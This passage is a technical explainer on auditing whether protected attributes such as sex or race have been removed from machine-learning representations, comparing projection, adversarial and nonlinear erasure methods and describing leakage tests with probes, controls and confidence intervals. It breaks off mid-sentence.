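# Auditing the removal of protected attributes from learned representations

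## What it means to remove a protected attribute from a representation

Most machine-learning systems that sort job applications, score loan applicants or read chest X-rays first turn each input into a representation, a list of numbers that later stages use in its place (also called an embedding or activation). A representation can contain information about a person's sex, race or religion. For more than a decade, researchers have developed methods for removing such information, known as fair representation learning and concept erasure. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) quotes Zemel and colleagues' 2013 statement of the aim, which is that a representation should "lose any information that can identify whether the person belongs to the protected subgroup" and keep as much of the rest as possible. Developers who apply these methods often report that they have removed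 the attribute, and an audit checks whether they have.

For example, a recruitment platform that serves many employers might use a model to turn each résumé it receives into a few hundred numbers. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, used a simple method to do this so that they could compare résumés. Each skill and job title has its own list of numbers, learned from text, and the method averages the lists for those that appear in a résumé. Large language models compute richer lists in more steps.

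The protected attribute, Z, is the characteristic that the representation should not reveal, which on this platform is the applicant's sex. The task label, Y, is what the system should predict, which here is whether the applicant suits the job. In practice, Y is a proxy taken from the records. Parasurama and Sedoc knew only whether the firm had called an applicant back, and if a recruiter was biased, the callbacks would carry that bias into Y. A removal step is any procedure that changes the representation, or the training that produces it, to remove information about Z.

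### One representation, many employers

The platform computes each list once and supplies it to everyone. One employer uses it to predict suitability, another to sort applicants into job families, and a third to estimate how long a recruit will stay. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) describes this arrangement as a data owner selling to vendors whose aims are unknown. The owner has to guard against vendors who care only about accuracy as well as those who may want to discriminate.

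If the representation held nothing about sex, no employer could use it to treat women and men differently, whatever the task. This is the reason to act on the representation and not on each employer's classifier. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, therefore place the responsibility for fairness on the producer of the data. But this promise is much harder to keep than one about a single classifier. The platform cannot test tasks that nobody has thought of yet, and a fairness constraint tuned to one task may not carry over to another, as *KINDER* (2026) points out. The same paper notes that every removal step should destroy what predicts Z and preserve the rest, even though the two overlap.

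### Why deleting the column is not enough

Deleting the "sex" field before the model receives the data, which researchers call fairness through unawareness, fails because of proxies, features that correlate with Z and can stand in for it. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) calls this "redundant encoding" and gives the example of a Facebook profile. Deleting the fields for sex and for "interested in" almost surely does not hide that a user is gay, because months of online activity still show it.

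Proxies that are individually weak can together predict a protected attribute well. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, gives the example of a browsing history, which reveals a great deal about a person's sex even though each website visit reveals almost nothing. The AUROC measures how well a score predicts sex as the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen woman above a randomly chosen man, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose that women and men differ by a fifth of a standard deviation on one normally distributed feature. Ranking applicants by that feature gives an AUROC of about 0.56. Summing a hundred such features, independent of one another within each sex, gives about 0.92. Real proxies overlap, so combining them raises the AUROC by less.

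*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with language models. The researchers wrote synthetic résumés for Singapore without names and added languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of particular groups. They asked the model Gemini 3 Flash for the applicant's gender and scored the answers by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. With languages alone, the score was 0.474. Activities raised it to 0.774, volunteering to 0.861 and hobbies to 0.980. The researchers chose these markers because they were stereotypical, so the scores show that a model can pick up such cues, but not how easily it could infer gender from an average résumé.

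Parasurama and Sedoc studied 709,000 real résumés from eight American IT firms. They trained a probe, a separate model whose only purpose is to predict Z, here gender. Leakage is the amount by which a representation improves that prediction over a guess made without it. To keep the probe from inferring gender from occupation alone, they paired each man's résumé with a woman's of similar skills, experience and education. On these pairs, a probe that used weighted word counts reached an AUROC of 0.85. Removing names, email addresses and other identifiers lowered this to 0.78, and also removing words such as "waitress" and "salesman" lowered it to 0.75. Deleting hobbies as well left it at 0.75. A stronger probe, the neural language model BigBird, reached 0.82 on the same stripped text. The words it relied on included "forklift" and "sergeant" for men, and "ballet" and "Wellesley" for women.

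### Four claims that go by the name of removal

If the platform applies a removal step and then announces that its representation no longer contains sex, that claim can mean at least four things.

1. The score claim: a bias score fell. The developer picks a number that expresses how far the representation is tied to sex, such as the distance between the average woman's list and the average man's, and shows that it is now smaller.
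2. The probe claim: no predictor in a stated class can recover Z better than a constant guess, a property known as guardedness. The class might be all weighted sums of the numbers.
3. The independence claim: the representation is statistically independent of Z. Every possible list of numbers is exactly as common among women as among men.
4. The decision claim: decisions that employers make from the representation no longer differ between women and men.

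The decision claim needs a further choice, since decisions can be equal in more than one sense. Write D = 1 for an invitation to interview. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two invitation rates:

gap = | P(D = 1 | Z = woman) − P(D = 1 | Z = man) |

Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced, compares only people with the same task label:

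P(D = 1 | Z = woman, Y = y) = P(D = 1 | Z = man, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1

Equalized odds requires that suitable women have the same chance of an invitation as suitable men, and unsuitable women the same chance as unsuitable men. An employer can satisfy this criterion and violate demographic parity, or the reverse. If 30% of the men and 20% of the women who apply are suitable, an employer who invites exactly the suitable applicants satisfies equalized odds but has a demographic parity gap of 0.10. An employer who invites men and women at the same rate, but chooses carefully among the men and carelessly among the women, has a gap of zero but violates equalized odds.

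A toy version of the platform shows how much the four claims differ. It is adapted from an example in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022). Equal numbers of women and men apply, and the representation after the removal step consists of two numbers, each either +1 or −1.

| Applicants | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the women | +1 | +1 |
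| The other half of the women | −1 | −1 |
| Half of the men | +1 | −1 |
| The other half of the men | −1 | +1 |

The women's average and the men's average are both (0, 0), so the distance between them is zero and the score claim holds as well as it can. The probe claim also holds for probes that rank applicants by a weighted sum. For any weights, the women's sums and the men's sums are each symmetric around zero, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. A logistic regression, the usual probe of this kind, can do no better than give every applicant a 50% chance of being a woman.

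Yet the representation reveals everyone's sex, because the product of the two numbers is +1 for every woman and −1 for every man. The independence claim is completely false, but a developer who had run only the first two tests would have reported complete success.

The gap between the shares of women and men invited depends on the employer's rule. An employer who invites everyone with a positive first number invites half of the women and half of the men, so the gap is zero. An employer who invites only those with two positive numbers, a rule that seems just as neutral, invites half of the women and none of the men, so the gap is 0.5. This second rule is also a crude probe, because guessing that everyone it selects is a woman and everyone else is a man is right for three applicants in four. A claim about what a probe can detect should therefore state how the probe is scored. In this example,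 weighted sums fail when scored on ranking or the quality of predicted probabilities, but succeed when scored on correct guesses at a chosen cut-off.

### Which claim implies which

Independence is the strongest of the four. If every list of numbers is equally common in both groups, no probe can beat a constant guess, and any score that compares the two groups' lists is zero. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) spell out the short proof that a decision computed from the representation alone is also independent of Z, so the demographic parity gap is zero for every employer and every task. The guarantee does not cover an employer who also receives first names or who sets a different cut-off for each sex.

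Equalized odds requires the representation to be independent of Z among people with the same task label, which full independence from Z does not guarantee. Parikh and colleagues show that when women and men differ in how often they are suitable, full independence rules out equalized odds unless the predictions are useless.

None of the weaker claims implies independence. A score that measures one direction can fall to zero while sex can still be predicted from the others, as *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) reported for debiased word embeddings. Parasurama and Sedoc found the same pattern in the résumé data. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.67 with word embeddings from which other researchers had subtracted a gender direction, against 0.68 with the untreated ones. A failed probe is evidence only about its own class of probes. The increase from 0.75 to 0.82 on identical text came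 entirely from using a better probe.

Equal decisions are the weakest evidence of removal. Hardt and colleagues reach equalized odds by using the protected attribute Z to adjust a finished predictor, so their method needs Z at the moment of decision and removes nothing. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, do edit the internal representations of language models that screen résumés, and they bring the differences in interview rates below 2.5%. They state that they are not trying to erase every trace of race or gender from the model, so their claim is about decisions.

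Decisions can establish independence only if we consider every possible decision rule. Madras and colleagues use the statistical distance between the two groups' representations, which is the largest demographic parity gap that any yes-or-no rule could produce from them. It is zero exactly when the representation is independent of Z. In the toy example it is 1, because an employer could invite only those whose product is +1. An employer who finds a gap of zero has shown that its own rule is harmless, but the platform's other customers can't conclude anything about their rules from that result.

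Exact independence is an ideal that none of the methods Parikh and colleagues tried achieved. On five tabular datasets, probes still reached an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.58 under the best settings. Realistic claims about removal are therefore about how much leakage remains.

### What an audit adds

A developer can honestly call any of the four results "removal", so an audit first adds a claim specific enough to be proved false. The claim should specify the attribute, the version of the representation, the kind of removal, the class of probes if there is one, and the leakage that would count as failure. It should also specify the population, because a probe's success depends on the people in the test data and, as Parikh and colleagues note, is not a property of the model alone.

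The next step is to run a test that could refute the claim that the attribute has been removed. Some reassuring results do not come from such a test. Parasurama and Sedoc deleted up to 40,000 of the words most indicative of gender from their test résumés, and the probe's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.54. They state that they did not retrain the probe on the shortened text. The drop shows that the original probe had lost its cues, but a retrained probe might have found others, so the result cannot support a claim that the résumés no longer reveal gender.

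Finally, somebody other than the developer must be able to repeat the test. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) assigns this role to a data regulator, separate from the data producer and the data user. In lending, for example, the regulator could be a government authority, the producer a credit bureau and the user a bank. Hardt and colleagues point out that equalized odds depends only on the decisions, the outcomes and the protected attribute, so an auditor can check it without access to the system's internals. Testing a claim about the representation requires the representation itself and a record of each person's Z. Gonen and Goldberg could run their tests because the developers had published the embeddings. Hiring vendors usually disclose less, and *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), a study of résumés written by language models, names their limited disclosure of screening criteria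 as a substantial obstacle to independent audits.

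## How removal methods work and what each one promises

Removal methods differ in the condition they impose on the representation, and that condition determines which of the four claims a developer can support. Projection methods delete one or more directions from the finished lists of numbers. Adversarial training changes how the model learns to produce the lists. Nonlinear erasure passes the finished lists through a function trained to make the women's lists and the men's lists indistinguishable. All of these methods need a sample of people whose protected attribute the developer knows, but they don't need the attribute afterwards, so the recruitment platform could treat a new applicant's list without asking for the applicant's sex.

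### Deleting directions

In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a way to remove gender from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent single words. It starts from pairs such as "he" and "she" and subtracts one list from the other in each pair. The differences point in roughly the same direction. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, define this gender direction, g, as the principal component of the differences, the single direction that accounts for most of their variation. Words that are gendered by definition, such as "he" and "she", keep their component along g. From the list of every gender-neutral word, the removal step subtracts that component, where g has length 1:

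x′ = x − (x · g) g

The promise is that x′ · g = 0 for these gender-neutral words. This covers only their score along g, and Gonen and Goldberg found that other directions can still reveal gender.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses labeled data to learn which directions to remove. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) describes the method as training a linear classifier to predict Z, deleting the direction that this classifier uses, and repeating with a new classifier trained on what is left. Each round makes only that round's classifier useless, and the next one can still find another direction, so INLP may need many rounds.

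*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) compares how many dimensions two methods delete when removing part-of-speech information, in 18 categories, from the language model BERT's 768-dimensional representations. After 20 rounds, iterative nullspace projection (INLP) had deleted 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common category. The paper's own method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), deleted 17 dimensions.

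### What equal group means guarantee

LEACE needs so few dimensions because it is based on an exact condition for success, called linear guardedness. Under this condition, no predictor that computes a score b + w · x has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss. The loss is the penalty for a wrong or overconfident prediction. It is convex if the penalty at the average of two scores never exceeds the average of the two penalties. Squared error and the log loss of logistic regression are convex, but the share of wrong yes-or-no answers is not.

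Belrose and colleagues proved that linear guardedness holds exactly when every group has the same mean representation. This is equivalent to two other conditions: each number in the representation has zero covariance with the protected attribute Z, and every linear score has the same average in every group.

Equal group means are enough to prevent a linear probe from beating the best constant guess. A linear probe's average score over a group equals its score at the group's mean representation. Because the loss is convex, the probe's average loss in the group is at least its loss at that mean. If the groups' means are equal, the probe therefore does no better than giving everyone the score of the common mean, which is a constant guess. Equal means are also necessary, because if they differ, a small change to the weights along the difference lowers the log loss below that of the best constant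 guess.

A representation can meet this condition and still reveal the group, even if it is only a single number. Suppose that group A has the values −1 and +1, that group B has −3 and +3, and that all four are equally common. Both means are 0. A logistic regression that ignores the number and gives everyone a 50% chance of belonging to B has a log loss of 0.69. Any nonzero weight on the number raises the loss, and a weight of 1 raises it to 1.18. As a ranking score, the number has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Yet its absolute value is 1 for everyone in A and 3 for everyone in B, so a probe that can compute absolute values identifies the group every time. LEACE would return these numbers unchanged, because their covariance with the group is already zero.

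A cut-off can still reveal something about a person's group. In the earlier toy example, the rule "above 2 means B" is right for three of the four values. Linear guardedness makes the groups' average scores equal, but it doesn't limit how many people in each group score above a threshold.

### How LEACE equalizes the means

Many functions make the group means equal, including one that replaces every list with zeros. LEACE computes the one that changes the lists least, measured by the average squared distance between old and new, among all functions that multiply the list by a matrix and add a constant. The formula is

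r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the mean list over everyone. W is the whitening transformation, which makes the numbers uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1, and W⁺ reverses it. P is the orthogonal projection onto the whitened directions that covary with Z. In words, the method whitens an applicant's list, isolates the part that covaries with sex, converts that part back to the original units and subtracts it. If the attribute has two values and no number in the list is redundant, the formula reduces to

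r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)] / [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ]

where δ is the difference between the two group means and Σ is the covariance matrix of the numbers.

A case adapted from the appendix of *LEACE* shows the reason for whitening. Each applicant has a skill score s, which is +1 or −1 and unrelated to sex, and a mixed score s + z, where z is +1 for women and −1 for men.

- Deleting the direction between the group means wipes out the mixed score and leaves (s, 0).
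- INLP deletes everything. Its classifier separates women from men perfectly by subtracting the skill score from the mixed score. Removing that direction leaves two copies of s + z/2, whose means still differ between the sexes, so another round removes those too and leaves (0, 0).
- LEACE subtracts z from the mixed score and leaves (s, s).

All three methods remove sex from the representation. The average squared change is 2 for deleting the direction between the means, 3 for INLP and 1 for LEACE.

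Methods with the same guarantee about leakage can therefore differ in how much other information they destroy. Spectral attribute removal (SAL), an earlier method, also equalizes the group means when it removes all the relevant directions, so it has the same guarantee as LEACE. But it ignores correlations between the numbers in a representation. Belrose and colleagues used both methods to remove parts of speech from every layer of the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 bits per byte of text to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. Deleting the same number of random directions left it at 0.69.

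They treated every layer, in order, because linear guardedness is a property of one list at one point in the system, and a nonlinear function applied afterwards can undo it. In the example above, a later layer that computed the absolute value would change the two means from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3.

The standard test data for protected attributes are about 400,000 short online biographies, each labeled with one of 28 professions and a binary gender. After LEACE was applied to BERT's representations of these biographies, a logistic regression could no longer predict gender from them better than chance, and the accuracy of an existing profession classifier fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap in true positive rates, which is the difference in how often the classifier recognizes women's and men's actual professions, fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers fitted a new classifier to the treated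 representations, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap went back up to 0.158. The theorem allows this, because women's and men's representations can have equal means over all biographies but different means among nurses or surgeons. The new classifier's results would be the relevant ones for the platform's customers, because each customer trains its own classifier.

The theorem also assumes that the developer knows the true means and covariances, but in practice the developer estimates them from a sample. After removal, the groups' means are exactly equal in that sample, nearly equal for new people from the same population, and possibly quite unequal after a change in who applies.

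### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training needs more than projection does: the original inputs, the task labels Y, the attribute labels Z and control over the model's training. It involves an encoder h that turns an input into a list, a classifier c that predicts Y from the list, and an adversary a that predicts Z from the same list. In the version that Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, used, the adversary minimizes its own loss,

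L(a(h(x)), z)

while the encoder and the classifier minimize a loss with two parts,

L(c(h(x)), y) − λ L(a(h(x)), z)

The first part rewards lists that predict the task. The minus sign in front of the second part rewards lists on which the adversary fails, and λ sets how much that counts. A gradient-reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary lets all three train at once. It passes the list through unchanged, but when the training algorithm sends back its corrections to the weights, the layer multiplies them by −λ, so a correction that would help the adversary pushes the encoder the opposite way. This method produces a new encoder, whose lists need no further treatment.

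If the encoder defeated the best possible adversary of a given kind, its representations would guard the protected attribute Z against every probe of that kind. A training run does not establish this, because at each step the encoder has to defeat only the adversary's current weights. The encoder keeps changing as the adversary trains, so the adversary may never become the best of its kind.

Elazar and Goldberg showed how large the difference can be. They trained an encoder on 166,000 tweets to predict sentiment while hiding the author's race. The two race labels were inferred from dialect and equally common, so chance was 50%. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%. But when they froze the encoder and trained a fresh probe with the same architecture on the same tweets, it reached 56.0%. The same kind of attack on tweets not used in the adversarial training reached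 59.7%. Without any adversary, a probe had reached 64.5%. Adversarial training removed a good part of the leakage and lowered sentiment accuracy by about three percentage points, but the 56.0% result means that roughly two fifths of the leakage above chance remained.

They tried to strengthen the adversary by giving it up to 8,000 hidden units, raising λ and training several adversaries at once. These changes helped, but none removed all the demographic information, and values of λ above 5 made the main task untrainable. An adversary's own score at the end of training is therefore poor evidence of removal, and an audit should not report it as a leakage test.

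### Matching whole distributions

A method has to match the groups' entire distributions, not just their means, to defeat probes that can compute absolute values or any other function. The three recent methods below do this with closely related measures.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two groups through a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two lists are. A Gaussian kernel gives identical lists a similarity of 1 and lets the score fall towards 0 as they move apart. The discrepancy is

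MMD² = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

With a Gaussian kernel, MMD² is zero only if the two distributions are identical. If group A has the values ±1, group B has ±3 and the kernel has width 1, the average kernel value is 0.568 within A, 0.500 within B and 0.068 between them, so MMD² is 0.93 even though the group means are equal. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures whether people with similar lists also tend to have the same value of Z. For an attribute with two values and fixed group sizes, it is a multiple of MMD². The methods differ mainly in the function they apply to the lists and in how they decide what to keep.

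**LEOPARD** (Saillenfest and Lemberger, July 2025) keeps the function linear. It searches for an orthogonal projection, P = UUᵀ, that retains a chosen number of dimensions and minimizes MMD² between the projected groups. A penalty term keeps U close to a true projection during training, and a final step replaces the result with the nearest exact one, so the deployed matrix differs slightly from the one that was optimized. A "cascaded" version first applies a form of LEACE, which gives it linear guardedness, and then searches the remaining dimensions. Linearity is a weakness in the one-number example, where a projection can only keep the number, which reveals the group, or delete it.

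**Obliviator**, introduced by Akbari and colleagues in March 2026, works in rounds of two steps. The first step trains a small neural network to lower the HSIC between its output and Z while raising the HSIC between its output and the information to keep, which is the original list, the list from the previous round and, if the developer has them, the task labels. The second step selects functions of the output that have no covariance with features of Z and the strongest covariance with the information to keep. The values of these functions are the input to the next round. The rounds continue until probes for Z are about as accurate as always guessing the majority group. For the values ±1 and ±3, a network could keep some useful information by outputting just the sign of the number, which is independent of the group because half of each group is positive and half negative.

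Earlier kernel methods mapped the lists to a large set of nonlinear features and applied linear erasure to those. Akbari and colleagues point out that this protects only against probes that are linear in the same features.

The method that Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, published in October 2026 is a conditional autoencoder. An encoder compresses the list into a code of 512 numbers. A decoder receives the code together with the person's actual value of Z and tries to reconstruct the original list. The training minimizes

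reconstruction error + λ · HSIC(code, Z)

Users receive only the code, and the encoder can leave Z out of it without making the reconstruction worse, because the decoder gets Z separately. In the one-number example, the ideal code is again the sign. The decoder multiplies it by 1 for members of A and by 3 for members of B, which recovers every value exactly.

Unlike the other methods here, the decoder can be given the opposite value of Z to produce a list for a person who is similar in other respects but belongs to the other group. The researchers call this steering. When they steered women's biographies, a fixed gender classifier labeled 99.92% of the BERT lists as men's.

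### How far the nonlinear guarantees reach

Of these three methods, the conditional autoencoder has the most formal theory. Simai and colleagues assume that the attribute Z and a remainder, statistically independent of each other, together determine each list, and that both can be recovered from it. They then prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of Z, the code retains all the information in the remainder. They call this combination perfect nonlinear guardedness. The theorem is easy to misread because it assumes independence from Z and proves only that nothing else has been lost, so it concerns selectivity and not completeness. The researchers also state that training on a finite sample may not reach the ideal conditions.

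There may also be no representation that omits the protected attribute and keeps all the other useful information. If skills in the applicant pool correlate with sex, some information about skill is also information about sex, and no method can erase all the information about sex without losing some about skill. Simai and colleagues gradually strengthened such a correlation in a simulation. Their probe never recovered the attribute from the code, but the method discarded more and more of the one useful quantity correlated with it.

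Akbari and colleagues prove no guarantee for the output of a training run and describe a closed-form guarantee for optimal nonlinear erasure as an open problem. Belrose and colleagues are more pessimistic and conjecture that blocking every nonlinear probe without wrecking the representation requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose. They reason that a representation could in principle contain Z in encrypted form, and a method that cannot decrypt it cannot find what to delete. No theorem here is a certificate, meaning a proved bound on what every possible classifier could recover.

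A removal method must be irreversible, whichever probe is used to audit it. A reversible step cannot remove anything, because anyone who knows the step can undo it and run a probe on the original representations. Projections are irreversible by construction. Simai and colleagues checked other methods in an experiment on toxic language, where probes recovered toxicity from a model's unaltered representations with 86.8% accuracy and chance was 50%. After a reversible method that matches the groups' means and covariances was applied, probes reached only 71.3%. When the researchers inverted the method, newly trained probes reached 84.9%.

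### What erasure costs, and who measured it

The biographies allow a rough comparison of the removal methods, with gender as the protected attribute and profession as the task. Always guessing "man" is correct for about 54% of the biographies. All rows use BERT's representations without further training of BERT. Values marked "about" come from plotted curves.

| Removal step | Gender accuracy of probe | Profession accuracy | Measured by |
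|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| LEOPARD after LEACE, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| LEOPARD after LEACE, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| Obliviator without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% | Simai and colleagues |
| Obliviator with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% | Simai and colleagues |
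| Conditional autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% | Simai and colleagues |

Near-complete nonlinear erasure thus lowers profession accuracy by 6 to 26 percentage points, compared with 2 for LEACE, which offers a weaker guarantee. The loss also depends on the data. Akbari and colleagues applied Obliviator to tweets until probe accuracy for race fell to 55%. Sentiment accuracy fell only from 75.4% to 74.5% when race and sentiment were unrelated in the sample, but from 72.4% to 57.8% when 80% of the happy tweets came from one racial group and 80% of the sad ones from the other. A small loss on balanced data therefore doesn't show that the loss will be small on a real applicant pool.

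The probes behind these figures differ in strength. Saillenfest and Lemberger used neural networks from a standard software library and averaged five runs, which is lenient because an attacker would keep the best run. Akbari and colleagues took the highest accuracy among ten probes, three neural networks and seven support vector machines, a type of classifier that can draw very irregular boundaries. The variety mattered in one experiment with a simplified version of their method, where the neural networks performed at chance while a support vector machine reached about 80%. The neural networks reached a similar level after the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, so the information had been present before and the networks had failed to learn it.

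Simai and colleagues used neural networks with five hidden layers as probes and kept the best of three attempts. But they trained each removal method five times and reported the run with the best balance of erasure and accuracy, which makes every method in their comparison look better, including their own. Other kinds of probe sometimes recovered more than the neural networks did. On a set of tweets where chance was 50.1%, a neural network recovered race from the code with 52.9% accuracy, but a probe that looks up the most similar tweets reached 57.3%.

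They also tested independence directly with a permutation test, which compares the measured HSIC with the values that arise after randomly shuffling the labels. At the 5% level they chose, the test should falsely detect dependence in about one sample in twenty if the code is independent of race. With 5,000 tweets per sample, it detected dependence in 13 of 20 samples on one dataset and 10 of 20 on another. With 1,000 tweets per sample, it detected dependence in none of 20, so an auditor with only that many records would have missed it. Their method had reduced HSIC at least 67-fold, so the remaining dependence is small, but these codes do not satisfy the independence claim.

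The table below shows what each method promises after a developer runs it. "Treated lists" are the representations after removal.

| Method | Formal promise | Data on which the promise holds | What an outsider needs in order to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender direction | No component along one chosen direction | The lists of the gender-neutral words that the developer treated | The direction, the treated lists and a record of which words the developer treated |
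| INLP | No component along the deleted directions; no bound on new linear probes | Every treated list | Treated lists, Z and a newly trained linear probe |
| LEACE | No linear probe beats a constant guess under any convex loss | Exactly on the sample used for fitting; approximately on new people from the same population | Treated lists and Z, for the fitting sample and a fresh one, to compare group means |
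| Adversarial training | None for a finished training run | None | Lists from the frozen encoder, Z and newly trained probes |
| LEOPARD | None against nonlinear probes; the cascaded version inherits linear guardedness | For the cascaded version, as for LEACE | Treated lists, Z, a comparison of means and several kinds of nonlinear probe |
| Obliviator | None for a finished training run; an HSIC of exactly zero would mean independence | None | Treated lists, Z and several kinds of nonlinear probe |
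| Conditional autoencoder | If the code is independent of Z and the reconstruction perfect, all other information survives | An ideal population in which the rest of the list is independent of Z | Original lists, codes, decoder and Z, with thousands of records for an independence test |

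## Testing for leakage after removal

No nonlinear removal method comes with a guarantee for the lists it actually produces, and LEACE's guarantee covers only linear probes, so developers and auditors have to measure whether a removal step worked. The basic test is to train a new probe on treated lists and see how well it predicts Z for people outside its training data. Depending on how the tester sets up the test, the same treated lists can give a score of exactly chance or close to 0.9.

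### The procedure

Suppose that the recruitment platform wants to show an auditor that its treated lists no longer reveal sex. The test has six steps.

1. **Fix the claim.** Before anyone sees a result, the platform writes down a specific claim of the kind described in the first section. It might claim that no logistic regression, tree ensemble or neural network predicts the sex of its American applicants with an AUROC above 0.55.
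2. **Split the data by person.** Everything that comes from one person goes into the same part. If one woman's résumés from 2024 and 2025 fall into different parts, a probe can recognize her career and recall her label, which exaggerates how much the lists reveal about strangers.
3. **Fit the removal step on part A.** The platform then freezes it and applies it unchanged to everyone else.
4. **Train fresh probes on part B.** They see only treated lists and Z. A small validation set, also from part B, decides when to stop training and which probe to use.
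5. **Score the probes on part C**, which contains people who played no role in fitting the removal step or the probes.
6. **Report an interval** with each score.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) used a scheme of this kind in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* to test LEACE on CelebA, a public collection of 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people (about 20 each). They divided the people as follows and rotated the parts five times, so that everyone was in part C once.

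| Part | Share of people | Use |
|---|---|---|
| A, training | about 58% | Fit the removal step; train classifiers for the task |
| A, validation | about 6% | Choose settings for the task classifiers |
| B, training | about 14% | Train the probes for Z |
| B, validation | about 2% | Stop the training of the probes and choose between them |
| C | 20% | Score the probes and the task classifiers |

Separating A from B reflects what a real attacker would have. An employer knows the sex of the applicants it has interviewed and holds their treated lists. It can train a probe on those lists and apply it to all other applicants without access to the removal step.

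To compute the interval, He and colleagues drew people at random from part C, with replacement, to form a new sample of the same size. They did this 1,000 times, recalculated the score each time and reported the middle 95% of the results. Drawing people rather than photographs matters because 20 photographs of one person contain much less information than photographs of 20 people. This kind of interval accounts for chance in who ended up in part C but not for chance in training a probe, so the tester should also train each probe several times from different random starting points.

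Models with almost the same probe AUROC can get different audit results because the intervals around it differ. Parikh and colleagues measured how much the risk scores of chest X-ray models revealed about sex among patients with the same diagnosis label. A model passed only if the upper end of the interval for the probe's AUROC was at most 0.55. For edema (fluid in the lungs), the AUROC was 0.510 to 0.515 in three training runs and the upper ends were 0.540 to 0.545, so all three passed. For an enlarged heart, the AUROC was almost the same, 0.514 to 0.516, but the upper ends were 0.557 to 0.559, so all three failed.

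Removal steps that use randomness need an additional test, because probing one output per input can miss leakage. A variational bottleneck, for example, draws each list at random from a distribution that the encoder computes, so the same X-ray can produce a different list each time. When Parikh and colleagues probed a single draw per patient, the AUROC for sex was between 0.502 and 0.536, and all three settings passed. The method failed when they probed the mean list or several draws for the same patient, because averaging cancels the noise. A platform that recomputes its lists whenever an employer asks would be open to this attack.

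### Two controls

A low score after removal could also come from a bad probe. The positive control is to train the same probe, with the same settings and the same people, on the untouched lists. If it reaches 0.96 there and 0.52 on the treated lists, the removal step probably caused the drop. If it reaches only 0.53 on the untouched lists, the 0.52 is uninformative. The two scores also give the share of the leakage that is left:

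share left = (score on treated lists − chance) / (score on untouched lists − chance)

This control shows only that the probe can learn the strong, simple signal in untouched lists, but any signal left after removal may be weak and complex. A stricter control would be to plant a weak signal, for instance one that allows an AUROC of at most 0.55, in lists that contain no other trace of Z, and check whether the probe detects it.

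The negative control shows what score the procedure gives when there is nothing to learn. The tester shuffles the labels in the probe's training data, so that each list is paired with a random person's Z, then trains and scores the probe as usual. The average score over many shuffles should be 0.5, and the spread shows how much the score varies by chance. He et al. used the 97.5th percentile of the shuffled runs as their threshold for detecting leakage. They shuffled only among people with the same task label because their main tests compared such people. The threshold was 0.523 on CelebA and 0.578 on a smaller hospital dataset, where one of the groups they compared was very small. A score of 0.56 would therefore have been evidence of leakage on CelebA but indistinguishable from noise on the hospital dataset.

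Shuffling can also expose a faulty split between training and test data. Suppose the tester gives each person a random label and uses it for all of that person's records throughout the data. A probe tested only on people it was not trained on cannot beat chance, so a score well above 0.5 means that some people are in both the training and test data and the probe is recognizing them.

### Why a linear probe must score 0.5 on LEACE's fitting data

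Without separate data for fitting and testing, a developer can easily run a test that LEACE always passes. LEACE makes the group means exactly equal in the data it is fitted on, so no linear probe can have a lower average loss on that data than the best constant guess. Logistic regression has a strictly convex loss, so this constant guess is the only optimum, and a fully trained probe gives everyone the same score. AUROC counts each tied pair as half a success, so the result is exactly 0.5.

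He and colleagues call this check "probe-to-chance" and point out that it gives no evidence about leakage on new data. The check would give 0.5 even if a neural network could identify everyone's sex from the same representations. At most, it confirms that the developer ran LEACE without a programming error.

The AUROC of 0.5 applies only to the fitted probe, and another weighted sum of the features may still rank people a little better than chance. Suppose that such a sum is −1 for two thirds of group A and +2 for the rest, while it is +1 for two thirds of group B and −2 for the rest. Both groups have a mean of zero, so logistic regression gives the sum zero weight. But a random member of A has a higher value than a random member of B in five cases out of nine, which is an AUROC of 0.56.

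On new people the means are only approximately equal, because LEACE estimated them from a sample. He and colleagues derive a rough upper figure for the linear leakage that this error leaves behind:

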